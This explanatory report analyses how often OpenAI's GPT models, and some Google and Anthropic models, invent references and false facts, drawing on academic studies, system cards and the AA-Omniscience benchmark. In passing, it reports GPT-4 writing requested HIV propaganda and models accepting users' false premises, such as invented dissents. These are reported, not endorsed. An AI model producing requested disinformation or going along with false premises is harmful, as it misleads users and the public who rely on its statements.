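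GPT-4 did not improve on GPT-3.5 in every respect. Small errors, such as a wrong year or journal name, affected 4.2% of GPT-3.5's references and 4.6% of GPT-4's. Among the real articles cited, Lehr and colleagues found no significant difference in how many were relevant to the topic (48% for GPT-3.5 and 54% for GPT-4).

The smallest gain was in medicine. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) gave each model the selection criteria from 11 published reviews of randomized trials on rotator cuff (shoulder) injuries and asked it to find suitable trials. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its references (55 of 139) and GPT-4 hallucinated 28.6% (34 of 119). Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, hallucinated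 91%.

Chelli and colleagues report that these differences are highly significant (P < 0.001), but their test covers all three models, and its result is due mostly to Bard. A chi-square test on the two GPT models alone gives a P value of about 0.06. GPT-4 was probably better here, but this study can't establish that.

| Study | Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | References in student-style papers | 55% | 18% |
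| Lehr and colleagues | Psychology articles presented as real | 36% | 5% |
| Lehr and colleagues | The same, plus fictions with a warning | 39% | 23% |
| Chelli and colleagues | Trials of rotator cuff treatments | 40% | 29% |

GPT-4 hallucinated less than GPT-3.5 in all four rows, and each row is a fair comparison of the two models. The rows are not comparable with one another, though, because the researchers used different definitions. Walters and Wilder, for instance, counted a near match as a real work with an error in its reference.

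In Lehr and colleagues' results by topic, GPT-3.5 invented more references as topics narrowed, but GPT-4 showed no robust trend. This complicates the apparent pattern in the table, where GPT-4's advantage shrank as the subject became more specialized. On the narrowest topics, the models also more often replied that they knew of no such articles, which lowered the hallucination rate but did not reflect greater knowledge.

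Later models still invented references. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, a later test of general chatbots and one specialist medical tool, found that every tool except the specialist one did so. Smaller errors also persisted. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a 2025 study of GPT-4o, 36% of the references to real journal articles had a wrong DOI, the permanent identifier that links to an article.

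### Legal questions from simple to complex

OpenAI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could seem much alike in casual conversation, but that GPT-4's advantage would appear once a task was complex enough. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed test of this claim for hallucinations.

They sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of American federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts. They wrote 14 tasks and sorted them into three levels of complexity.

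- **Simple:** say whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is, and who wrote the opinion.
- **Moderate:** say whether the court affirmed or reversed the earlier decision, quote from the opinion, name a case it cites, and give the year in which a later decision overruled it.
- **Complex:** say whether two cases agree, and describe a case's facts, its procedural posture (how it reached the court), its later history, the central legal question and the holding, which is the rule it established.

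Nine of the tasks have answers that Dahl and colleagues could look up. For the other five, all of them complex, they asked the model each question twice, with settings that allow its answers to vary, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If the answers did, at least one had to be false. The test misses cases where a model gives the same false answer twice, so it measures only a minimum rate of hallucination. These rates are also based on only 100 cases per court.

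GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time on the questions with known answers, the lowest rate of the four models. Meta's Llama 2 had the highest rate, at 88%, with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 in between. Dahl and colleagues did not count abstentions as hallucinations, so these rates count only wrong answers.

The next table averages their results over the tasks at each level. It omits the question of whether two cases agree, which they asked only about Supreme Court cases.

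| Tasks | Court | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Supreme Court | 38% | 42% |
| Simple | Courts of appeals | 64% | 51% |
| Simple | District courts | 69% | 52% |
| Moderate | Supreme Court | 85% | 71% |
| Moderate | Courts of appeals | 82% | 70% |
| Moderate | District courts | 98% | 84% |
| Complex | Supreme Court | at least 63% | at least 44% |
| Complex | Courts of appeals | at least 70% | at least 70% |
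| Complex | District courts | at least 59% | at least 69% |

Both models made many more errors on the moderate tasks than on the simple ones. The complex tasks can't be compared with these because their error rates are only minimums, and the true rates could be much higher. GPT-4 clearly did better than GPT-3.5 on the moderate tasks at every level of court, which fits OpenAI's description. On the complex tasks, its results relative to GPT-3.5 depended entirely on how well known the cases were. It was about 20 points better on Supreme Court cases, no better on appeals cases, and 10 points worse on district court cases.

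Most of that last gap comes from two tasks. GPT-4 contradicted itself on the procedural posture of 73% of district court cases and the later history of 48%, compared with 55% and 30% for GPT-3.5. Those differences are probably too large to be chance, but they may not mean that GPT-4 knew less. A model that gives more detail has more opportunities to contradict itself, and one that repeats the same wrong answer isn't counted as contradicting itself. The safest reading is that GPT-4 had no demonstrable advantage on complex questions about obscure cases.

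Complexity and obscurity are also hard to separate in this test. Naming the author of an opinion is supposed to be simple, yet GPT-4 got it wrong for 80% of Supreme Court cases and 96% of appeals cases. On the supposedly harder question of whether a court affirmed or reversed, which has only two possible answers, both models were wrong about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. On whether two Supreme Court cases agreed, GPT-4 was wrong 45% of the time and GPT-3.5 46%. The models seem to have erred mainly on facts that appear in few texts, whatever reasoning a question required.

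The prompt also affected the hallucination rates. When Dahl and colleagues asked for a quotation from an appeals court opinion without giving examples, both models had hallucination rates of about zero, presumably because they declined. When the prompt began with a few example questions and answers, GPT-3.5 produced a false quotation every time and GPT-4 did so 64% of the time. The rates in the table for simple and moderate tasks come from prompts with examples, which encouraged the models to answer.

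Dahl and colleagues also asked two kinds of questions with false premises, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on one and better on the other. When asked about a dissent by a Supreme Court justice who had not dissented, GPT-4 accepted the premise 69% of the time and GPT-3.5 34%. When asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it never overruled, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. Llama 2 almost never accepted either premise, but only because it rejected nearly everything, often by claiming that a real case or justice did not exist.

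### Evidence that GPT-4 was worse

A week after GPT-4's release, Axios reported in *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* on a test that seemed to contradict OpenAI directly. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, had written leading prompts based on 100 well-known false narratives. GPT-3.5 produced 80 of the narratives in January 2023, and GPT-4 produced all 100 in March, with fewer disclaimers and more persuasive writing. When asked to write a message for a Soviet-style propaganda campaign about how an American government laboratory had created HIV, GPT-3.5 debunked the claim, while GPT-4 wrote the message.

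NewsGuard measured how readily the models complied with requests for falsehoods. Such compliance is a real failing, but it isn't hallucination. The prompt asked for propaganda and the model supplied it, which doesn't show whether the model would have made the same claim if asked plainly where HIV came from. NewsGuard's result is compatible with OpenAI's, since a model may be both more accurate and more compliant. The two failings overlap when a question rests on a false premise, because going along with the user then produces a hallucination. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 could be too gullible about obviously false statements from users.

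Another objection is that "GPT-4" refers to several models, because OpenAI kept releasing new versions. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended to newer models) found that the new versions were not always better. The study asked each version to choose between a true answer and a hallucinated one on tasks covering general knowledge, dialogue and summaries. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 did best on knowledge and dialogue, and the April 2024 version did significantly worse. GPT-3.5 also got worse between its June and November 2023 releases, then partly recovered in its January 2024 release.

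Choosing between two answers is related to hallucination but different from it. A model could recognize a false answer and still invent another when writing its own, or the reverse. Liu, Cong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study free writing. Their results support the conclusion that an update can make a model worse at a specific task more strongly than the conclusion that GPT-4 hallucinated more in April than in January. They are also a reason to be careful about the studies above, which tested different versions. Walters and Wilder used the GPT-4 of April 2023, and Dahl and colleagues used a preview of GPT-4 Turbo from November.

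The most serious challenge came from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested 32 models from three families, including OpenAI's from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They phrased each kind of task in 15 ways, estimated how hard people would find each question, and classified the answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

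Larger models, and models with more training on instructions and human feedback, gave more correct answers. But they also avoided far fewer questions, and they gave wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. In an invented example, a model that goes from 20% correct, 20% wrong and 60% avoidant to 60% correct, 35% wrong and 5% avoidant has become much more capable but also gives more false answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people checking the output often missed the errors on difficult questions.

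How much of this counts as hallucination depends on the task. A wrong answer about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, clearly does, but a wrong sum or a badly solved anagram is closer to a mistake in following a procedure. "Avoidant" is also broader than abstention, because it includes rambling text that never answers the question. Early models, which weren't trained to follow instructions, could produce a lot of that, so some of the avoidance that disappeared was incompetence, and its disappearance did no harm.

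The study also provides less evidence about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than its title suggests. The sharpest contrast is between the early models without instruction training and the later ones with it, which include both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. When Zhou and colleagues compared those two, GPT-4 gave more correct answers mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and showed no clear improvement on easy ones. The opposite happened with complex questions about obscure court cases.

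### The size of the improvement

GPT-4 hallucinated less than GPT-3.5 on average. The improvement was clear in student papers, psychology references and most of the legal tasks, and none of those results depends on OpenAI's private tests. Its size varied widely for references presented as real, from about a quarter fewer inventions in Chelli and colleagues' study, where the result is uncertain, to 85% fewer in Lehr and colleagues'.

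Whether GPT-4 kept its advantage on harder tasks depended on what made them hard. It improved most clearly on difficult problems that a model can solve using the question and widely available knowledge, such as many that Zhou and colleagues set. It often improved less on problems that were hard because they required facts that few texts record, and it did not improve at all on complex questions about district court cases. OpenAI was right that GPT-4 was better at complex tasks in general, but a lawyer with an obscure case had little reason to trust it more than GPT-3.5.

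## Do OpenAI's own tests show its later models hallucinating less?

OpenAI publishes hallucination results in the system cards for most of its new models. The newer model usually does better, but OpenAI changed its tests several times between August 2025 and September 2026, so no single scale covers both GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra. The most useful results come from tests where OpenAI ran two models on the same prompts.

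### Short questions without search

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran SimpleQA without web search on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5's two main models. It treats GPT-4o as the predecessor of the fast model (gpt-5-main) and o3 as the predecessor of the reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking). The first two columns of figures are OpenAI's, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Abstentions | Error rate on attempts |
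|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| GPT-5, fast | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |

GPT-5 gave wrong answers to these obscure questions modestly less often than its predecessors. The fast model's wrong-answer share was five percentage points below GPT-4o's, and the reasoning model's was six points below o3's, which OpenAI called a "slight improvement". Most of each reduction came from abstaining more often. Compared with o3, the reasoning model got about one more question right in every hundred and abstained on about five more.

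In 2024, Wei and colleagues recorded a wrong-answer share of 61% for GPT-4o, nine points higher than OpenAI's figure of August 2025. That difference is larger than the fast model's five-point improvement over GPT-4o. OpenAI may have improved GPT-4o in the meantime or run the test differently. Against the 2024 figure, the fast model's improvement would be 14 points, but that comparison mixes two separate runs of the test.

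OpenAI left GPT-4.5 out of the table, so these figures don't show whether GPT-5 improved on it.

### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations with search

Because ChatGPT searches the web by default, OpenAI also tested the models with search on, using prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the same system card shows the results. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the other figures.

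| Model | False claims | Answers with a major false claim | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, fast | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

About one in five of o3's answers contained a major false claim, compared with about one in 21 of the GPT-5 reasoning model's, a much larger improvement than on SimpleQA. Shorter answers explain very little of the difference, because the GPT-5 model gave only 6% fewer correct claims per answer than o3 but about 70% fewer false ones.

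o3 did not hallucinate less than GPT-4o. The two models made false claims at almost the same rate, and slightly more of o3's answers contained a major error. A ChatGPT user who switched from GPT-4o to o3 in spring 2025 got a model that was better at reasoning but, on this evidence, no more reliable about facts.

The grader, a language model with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge the extracted claims independently, which produced the 75% agreement rate and the review of disagreements described earlier. This check could not reveal false claims that the grader had failed to extract. The 75% rate is also not high for claims like these, because if people found one claim in ten false, a grader that approved every claim would agree with them 90% of the time.

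The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. But if the two models were equally reliable, the grader would have to treat them very differently to produce the gap between 22.0% and 4.8%.

### Long factual answers

OpenAI also tested the models on prompts from LongFact and FActScore and had o3 grade the answers in two steps. First, o3 listed every factual claim in each answer that was relevant to the prompt. OpenAI then divided the claims into batches of ten and gave each batch to another copy of o3, which searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

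The rates without search come from OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and the rates with search come from its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The table gives the share of claims that were false, with the bars taken in the order of each chart's legend. The chart with search does not include GPT-4o or GPT-5's fast model.

| Model | LongFact concepts, search off / on | LongFact objects, search off / on | FActScore, search off / on |
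|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% / – | 1.1% / – | 5.6% / – |
| GPT-5, fast | 0.8% / – | 1.3% / – | 6.9% / – |
| o3 | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9% / 5.1% | 24.2% / 5.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 1.1% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% / 3.1% | 9.6% / 4.1% | 37.7% / 5.1% |
| GPT-5, small reasoning | 0.9% / 0.6% | 1.8% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |

OpenAI concluded from these results that GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without search. The figures support that. In biographies written without search, the error rate fell from nearly a quarter of claims with o3 to 3.7% with GPT-5's reasoning model. There is also no sign that o3, as the grader, favored its own answers, which got some of the worst grades.

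GPT-5 compares far less well with GPT-4o. Without search, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of about 1% on both parts of LongFact, slightly lower than the GPT-5 reasoning model's. In biographies, the reasoning model did better than GPT-4o (3.7% against 5.6%), but the fast model did slightly worse (6.9%). OpenAI's text discusses only the comparison with the earlier reasoning models, so the GPT-4o figures given here are correct only if the bars in OpenAI's chart match its legend. If they do, much of GPT-5's fivefold improvement reversed a deterioration that came with o3. OpenAI's earlier system card for o3 and o4-mini had also shown a deterioration, since both models hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

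GPT-4o may have kept its rates low by writing less or keeping to well-known facts. A similar effect may explain why GPT-5's reasoning model was so much better than o3 at biographies but only slightly better on SimpleQA. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of and still produce a good answer, but when a SimpleQA question asks for that date, the model has to guess or abstain.

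### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers harmful content, attempts to bypass the model's safety training, and image inputs, but has no section on hallucination. OpenAI published hallucination results for the model a month later, when it compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2.

For that comparison, OpenAI again used prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use and had a web-connected model grade the answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the share of answers without errors for the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Aigazine, a news site, reported figures from the new system card that also included GPT-5. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), quotes another set of figures from the news site Mashable. This set appears to be the one without search, because its GPT-5.1 figure matches OpenAI's.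 The sources differ slightly on GPT-5.2, so the table gives a range.

| Answers with an error | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8–6.1% |
| Search off | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9–12.0% |

GPT-5.1 hallucinated more than GPT-5 with search on, but less without it. With search, its answers contained errors about a fifth more often than GPT-5's. According to Aigazine, the share of false claims also rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, then fell to 0.8% with GPT-5.2.

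OpenAI's announcement said that errors were 30% less common in GPT-5.2's answers than in GPT-5.1's. That figure is for answers written with search, where the share containing an error fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, the share fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of about 6%. GPT-5.1 had made more errors with search than its predecessor, and roughly half of GPT-5.2's gain with search reversed that increase. OpenAI also ran each model at its highest reasoning setting, which was higher for GPT-5.2, so some of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning.

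OpenAI's announcement also seems to count answers with only minor errors as error-free. OpenAI reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers had no errors, which leaves 8.8% with at least one. Aigazine gives the same 8.8% as the share of answers with at least one *major* error.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day, was more cautious, describing GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI also used a classifier to select prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With search on, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five. This is presumably the rate per claim, since about 6% of whole answers overall contained a major error.

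These results aren't comparable with the ones from August. In August, GPT-5's reasoning model made false claims 4.5% of the time, and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. In December, for nominally the same model, the first figure fell to 1.1% but the second rose to 7.3%. OpenAI described the two tests in almost the same words, but the prompts, the grader, the length of the answers or the model itself must have changed.

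### Conversations that users had flagged

By April 2026, OpenAI was using a harder test. It had newer models respond to ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on cases where errors were harming users. Another reason was probably statistical, because if only about 1% of claims in ordinary conversations are false, it takes a very large sample to tell two good models apart.

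On this test, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. Someone who relied on a whole answer was therefore almost as likely to get a mistake from GPT-5.5 as from GPT-5.4. OpenAI attributed the gap between the two figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. If the first figure means that each claim was 23% less likely to be false, and errors are independent, about a quarter more claims per answer would explain the gap. It could instead mean that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, but then at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims must have been false. That is possible, since the test used conversations chosen because they contained errors.

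OpenAI tested its faster models on a wider selection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, introduced three sets of prompts:

- **Factuality-heavy:** prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts.
- **User-flagged:** conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model.
- **High-stakes:** difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

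OpenAI found significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three, especially the high-stakes prompts. In 2025, it had reported the share of answers with at least one *major* error, but in 2026 it reported the share with any factual error, so a higher figure would not mean that the models had become worse.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that it made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5 on the user-flagged conversations. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with an updated version of Sol. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on that update, gives error rates for Sol that are roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts.

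These two results are compatible because they compare against different models. The August result measures the change from GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast default, while the July result measures the change from GPT-5.5, the slower flagship. For the August comparison, van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, cites a still larger figure from OpenAI, 68% fewer answers with at least one error.

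In the July card, OpenAI also began to report how often a model repeated the specific error a user had flagged, alongside the share of answers with any error in the user-flagged test. If a user had complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong founding date for a company, a new model that got the date right but invented the founder's name would do well on the new measure and badly on the old one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors in total.

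### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same two measures for GPT-6 Astra in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The values appear only in a chart. The improvement was largest when the models had very little time to reason, so people who use the slower settings can expect a smaller benefit.

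OpenAI warned that it expects error rates on this test to be much higher than in ordinary use, because every conversation in the test had already led an earlier model into an error. For the same reason, the rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 12.9%, which came from ordinary conversations. Astra could have a higher error rate on the flagged conversations and still be much more reliable than GPT-4o.

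The written descriptions of the 2026 tests also don't say whether the models could search the web. Some of the cards mention web access, but only for the grader. Search roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2's answers with errors, so this omission makes it hard to tell whether the model itself improved or only its use of sources.

### How far the results can be trusted

Building a test from an earlier model's failures can exaggerate its successor's improvement, as the section on measurement explained, but the size of the effect depends on which models made the errors. OpenAI says the flagged conversations came from users of its "prior models" but doesn't name those models. If most of the errors came from models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison between Sol and Astra is reasonably fair, because neither made those errors. An older source seems likely, since OpenAI was already using such a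 test months before it released Sol. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is more doubtful.

The August results provide a rough check on whether selecting prompts from past failures produced most of the gains. If it did, the gains should be larger on the user-flagged prompts than on the factuality-heavy ones, which OpenAI chose by topic. But Sol's error rates fell by roughly 60% on both sets, and those of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell by roughly 30% on both. Selection therefore probably didn't create the improvement, at least in that comparison.

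Another risk is that OpenAI trains its models on the kinds of conversation it later tests them on. It did this with GPT-4, using answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false. In the hallucination sections of the 2026 cards, OpenAI doesn't say whether it still trains on flagged conversations. If it does, a model could learn to avoid known errors without becoming more reliable elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's July results showed far fewer repeated errors but only slightly fewer errors in total. Such training could explain this pattern, but so could OpenAI fixing the mistakes that users complained about most, which would be a real but narrow benefit.

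OpenAI also chooses what to publish. GPT-5.1, the update without a hallucination section, was also the one that did worse than its predecessor with search on, and OpenAI disclosed this only when it had a better model to announce. That may be a coincidence, since the addendum was short and GPT-5.1 had improved on its predecessor with search off. But the episode is a reason not to assume that a missing result is neutral.

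OpenAI's figures are good evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model gave fewer false answers than GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT use, and reasonable evidence that its successors have improved since, though unevenly and with at least one reversal. Multiplying the reductions wouldn't give a valid total for the whole period, because they differ in whether they cover fast or reasoning models, major errors or all errors, and typical or unusually difficult prompts.

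The figures also don't measure how often GPT-6 Astra is wrong in everyday use. The latest results here for ordinary ChatGPT prompts are from December 2025, for GPT-5.2. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 made errors in about one answer in 16 with search on, and about one in eight with search off.

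## Do independent tests show the same improvement?

Independent tests also show large improvements since GPT-4o, but the progress was less steady than in OpenAI's own results. AA-Omniscience is the most useful of these tests for comparing generations. Artificial Analysis, which doesn't develop language models, has run it on more than 200 of them and keeps most of the questions private. GPT-4o is the oldest OpenAI model in its March 2026 results, so the comparison starts there and not with the original GPT-4.

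### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these areas because they account for 44% of American wages and because people working in them increasingly use language models. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. One question is how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult males.

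An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people reviewed its work. The agent worked in four steps:

1. It took facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and wrote a question with a short, exact answer for each.
2. It rewrote ambiguous questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.
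3. It dropped questions that tested knowledge of a particular document and not of the subject, such as the date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.
4. It tried the remaining questions on models from several companies and used the results to make sure that the final set was difficult.

The tested models get no documents, web search or other tools. The prompt names the topic, asks for the answer without an explanation, and says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of three other models, including GPT-5. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched from a later Gemini model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It replaced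 the graders of two other tests at the same time, and most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording of the questions may favour other models in its family. Choosing questions that 2025 models found difficult may also have made the test slightly harder for those models than for later ones, as happened with SimpleQA. Their age puts older models at only a slight disadvantage, since fewer than 2% of the questions depend on facts first published in 2025.

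### The first results

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.

GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But GPT-5's AA hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about half of all the questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 got 36% right and only about 31% wrong, because it declined to answer much more often.

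The best model also depended on the subject. According to Jackson and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Grok 4, came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. The scores are scaled separately within each area, so they show which model was most reliable on legal questions, for example, but not whether legal questions produce more false answers than medical ones.

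### OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

The next table compares OpenAI's models on the original 6,000 questions. The accuracy figures and AA hallucination rates come from results Jackson and colleagues had published by March 2026, except for those of GPT-5.5, which date from April. The wrong-answer shares are calculated from these figures and rates. The "neither" column combines abstentions with partly correct answers.

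| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 24% | 45% | 31% | 59% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| o1 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| o3 | 38% | 54% | 8% | 87% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 49% | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 32% | 30% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 44% | 45% | 11% | 80% |
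| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

Accuracy nearly tripled between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, but the share of wrong answers did not fall steadily. That share reached 60% with GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from April 2025, and was still 49% with GPT-5. By this measure, GPT-5 hallucinated more than either version of GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 also gave more wrong answers than the November version of GPT-4o, which left half the questions without a full answer.

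The answers themselves became more reliable, though even GPT-5.5 still had a very high error rate. Excluding the few partly correct answers, about 61% of the answers from the November version of GPT-4o were wrong, compared with 55% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-5.5.

Whether GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 depends on the measure. Jackson and colleagues give it an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it answered 37% of all questions wrongly (57 minus 20), 12 points less than GPT-5. But it had a higher AA hallucination rate than GPT-5, because it answered wrongly on 86% of the questions it didn't get fully correct (37 out of 43). GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers overall because it got more questions right, but it was slightly worse at abstaining when it couldn't answer correctly.

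Some of these results agree closely with OpenAI's. OpenAI found that the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly was six percentage points lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for o3, and the independent results show a difference of five points. OpenAI also found that, without search, GPT-5.1 made fewer errors than GPT-5. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.1 gave 17 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 per hundred questions, but also three fewer right ones.

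OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.1 without search, but on AA-Omniscience the share of wrong answers rose from 32% for GPT-5.1 to 45% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 attempted about 19 more questions in every hundred but gave only about six more right answers. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.1, which could explain part of the increase. At the medium setting, though, GPT-5.2 had the same accuracy as GPT-5.1 and still gave more wrong answers (38%).

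Both results could be right, because in an ordinary conversation a model can leave out facts it doesn't know, but it can't when an AA-Omniscience question is directly about them. GPT-5.2 may have become slightly more reliable in ordinary conversations and less reliable on expert questions.

### Google's and Anthropic's models

Google's models improved in two different ways. The next table uses the same March 2026 results and adds three generations of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, with reasoning on.

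| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 22% | 56% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 32% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 40% | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it knew more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, a news report from the time of its launch, gives it an accuracy of 53%, 14 points above the previous record. Its AA hallucination rate was 88%, no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. (The article also gives figures of 39% and 81% for GPT-5.1, but those belong to GPT-5.)

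With Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, while the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%. Nearly all of that reduction came from questions that the model no longer tried to answer, or answered only partly. This shows that a developer can cut false answers almost in half without giving a model more knowledge.

Claude Sonnet started with a much lower share of wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 left more than half the questions without a full answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted more of them, which added about ten right answers and ten wrong ones per hundred questions. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than 4.5, but still gave more wrong answers than Claude Sonnet 4.

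### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra brought the largest improvement of any OpenAI release on this test since GPT-5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, at the maximum reasoning setting, the AA hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

Artificial Analysis concluded that Astra "hallucinates half as much" as Sol. This also holds for the wrong-answer share. Astra had fewer questions that it couldn't answer correctly, and it guessed on a much smaller proportion of them.

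Jackson and colleagues give Astra a net score of 44 at the high setting. If it scored about the same at the maximum setting, it got an estimated 63% of the questions right and 19% wrong, compared with an estimated 59% right and 38% wrong for Sol. Sol would then have given about as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own tests show a similar pattern, in which Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and Astra made substantially fewer.

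### The harder version of October 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added some new ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

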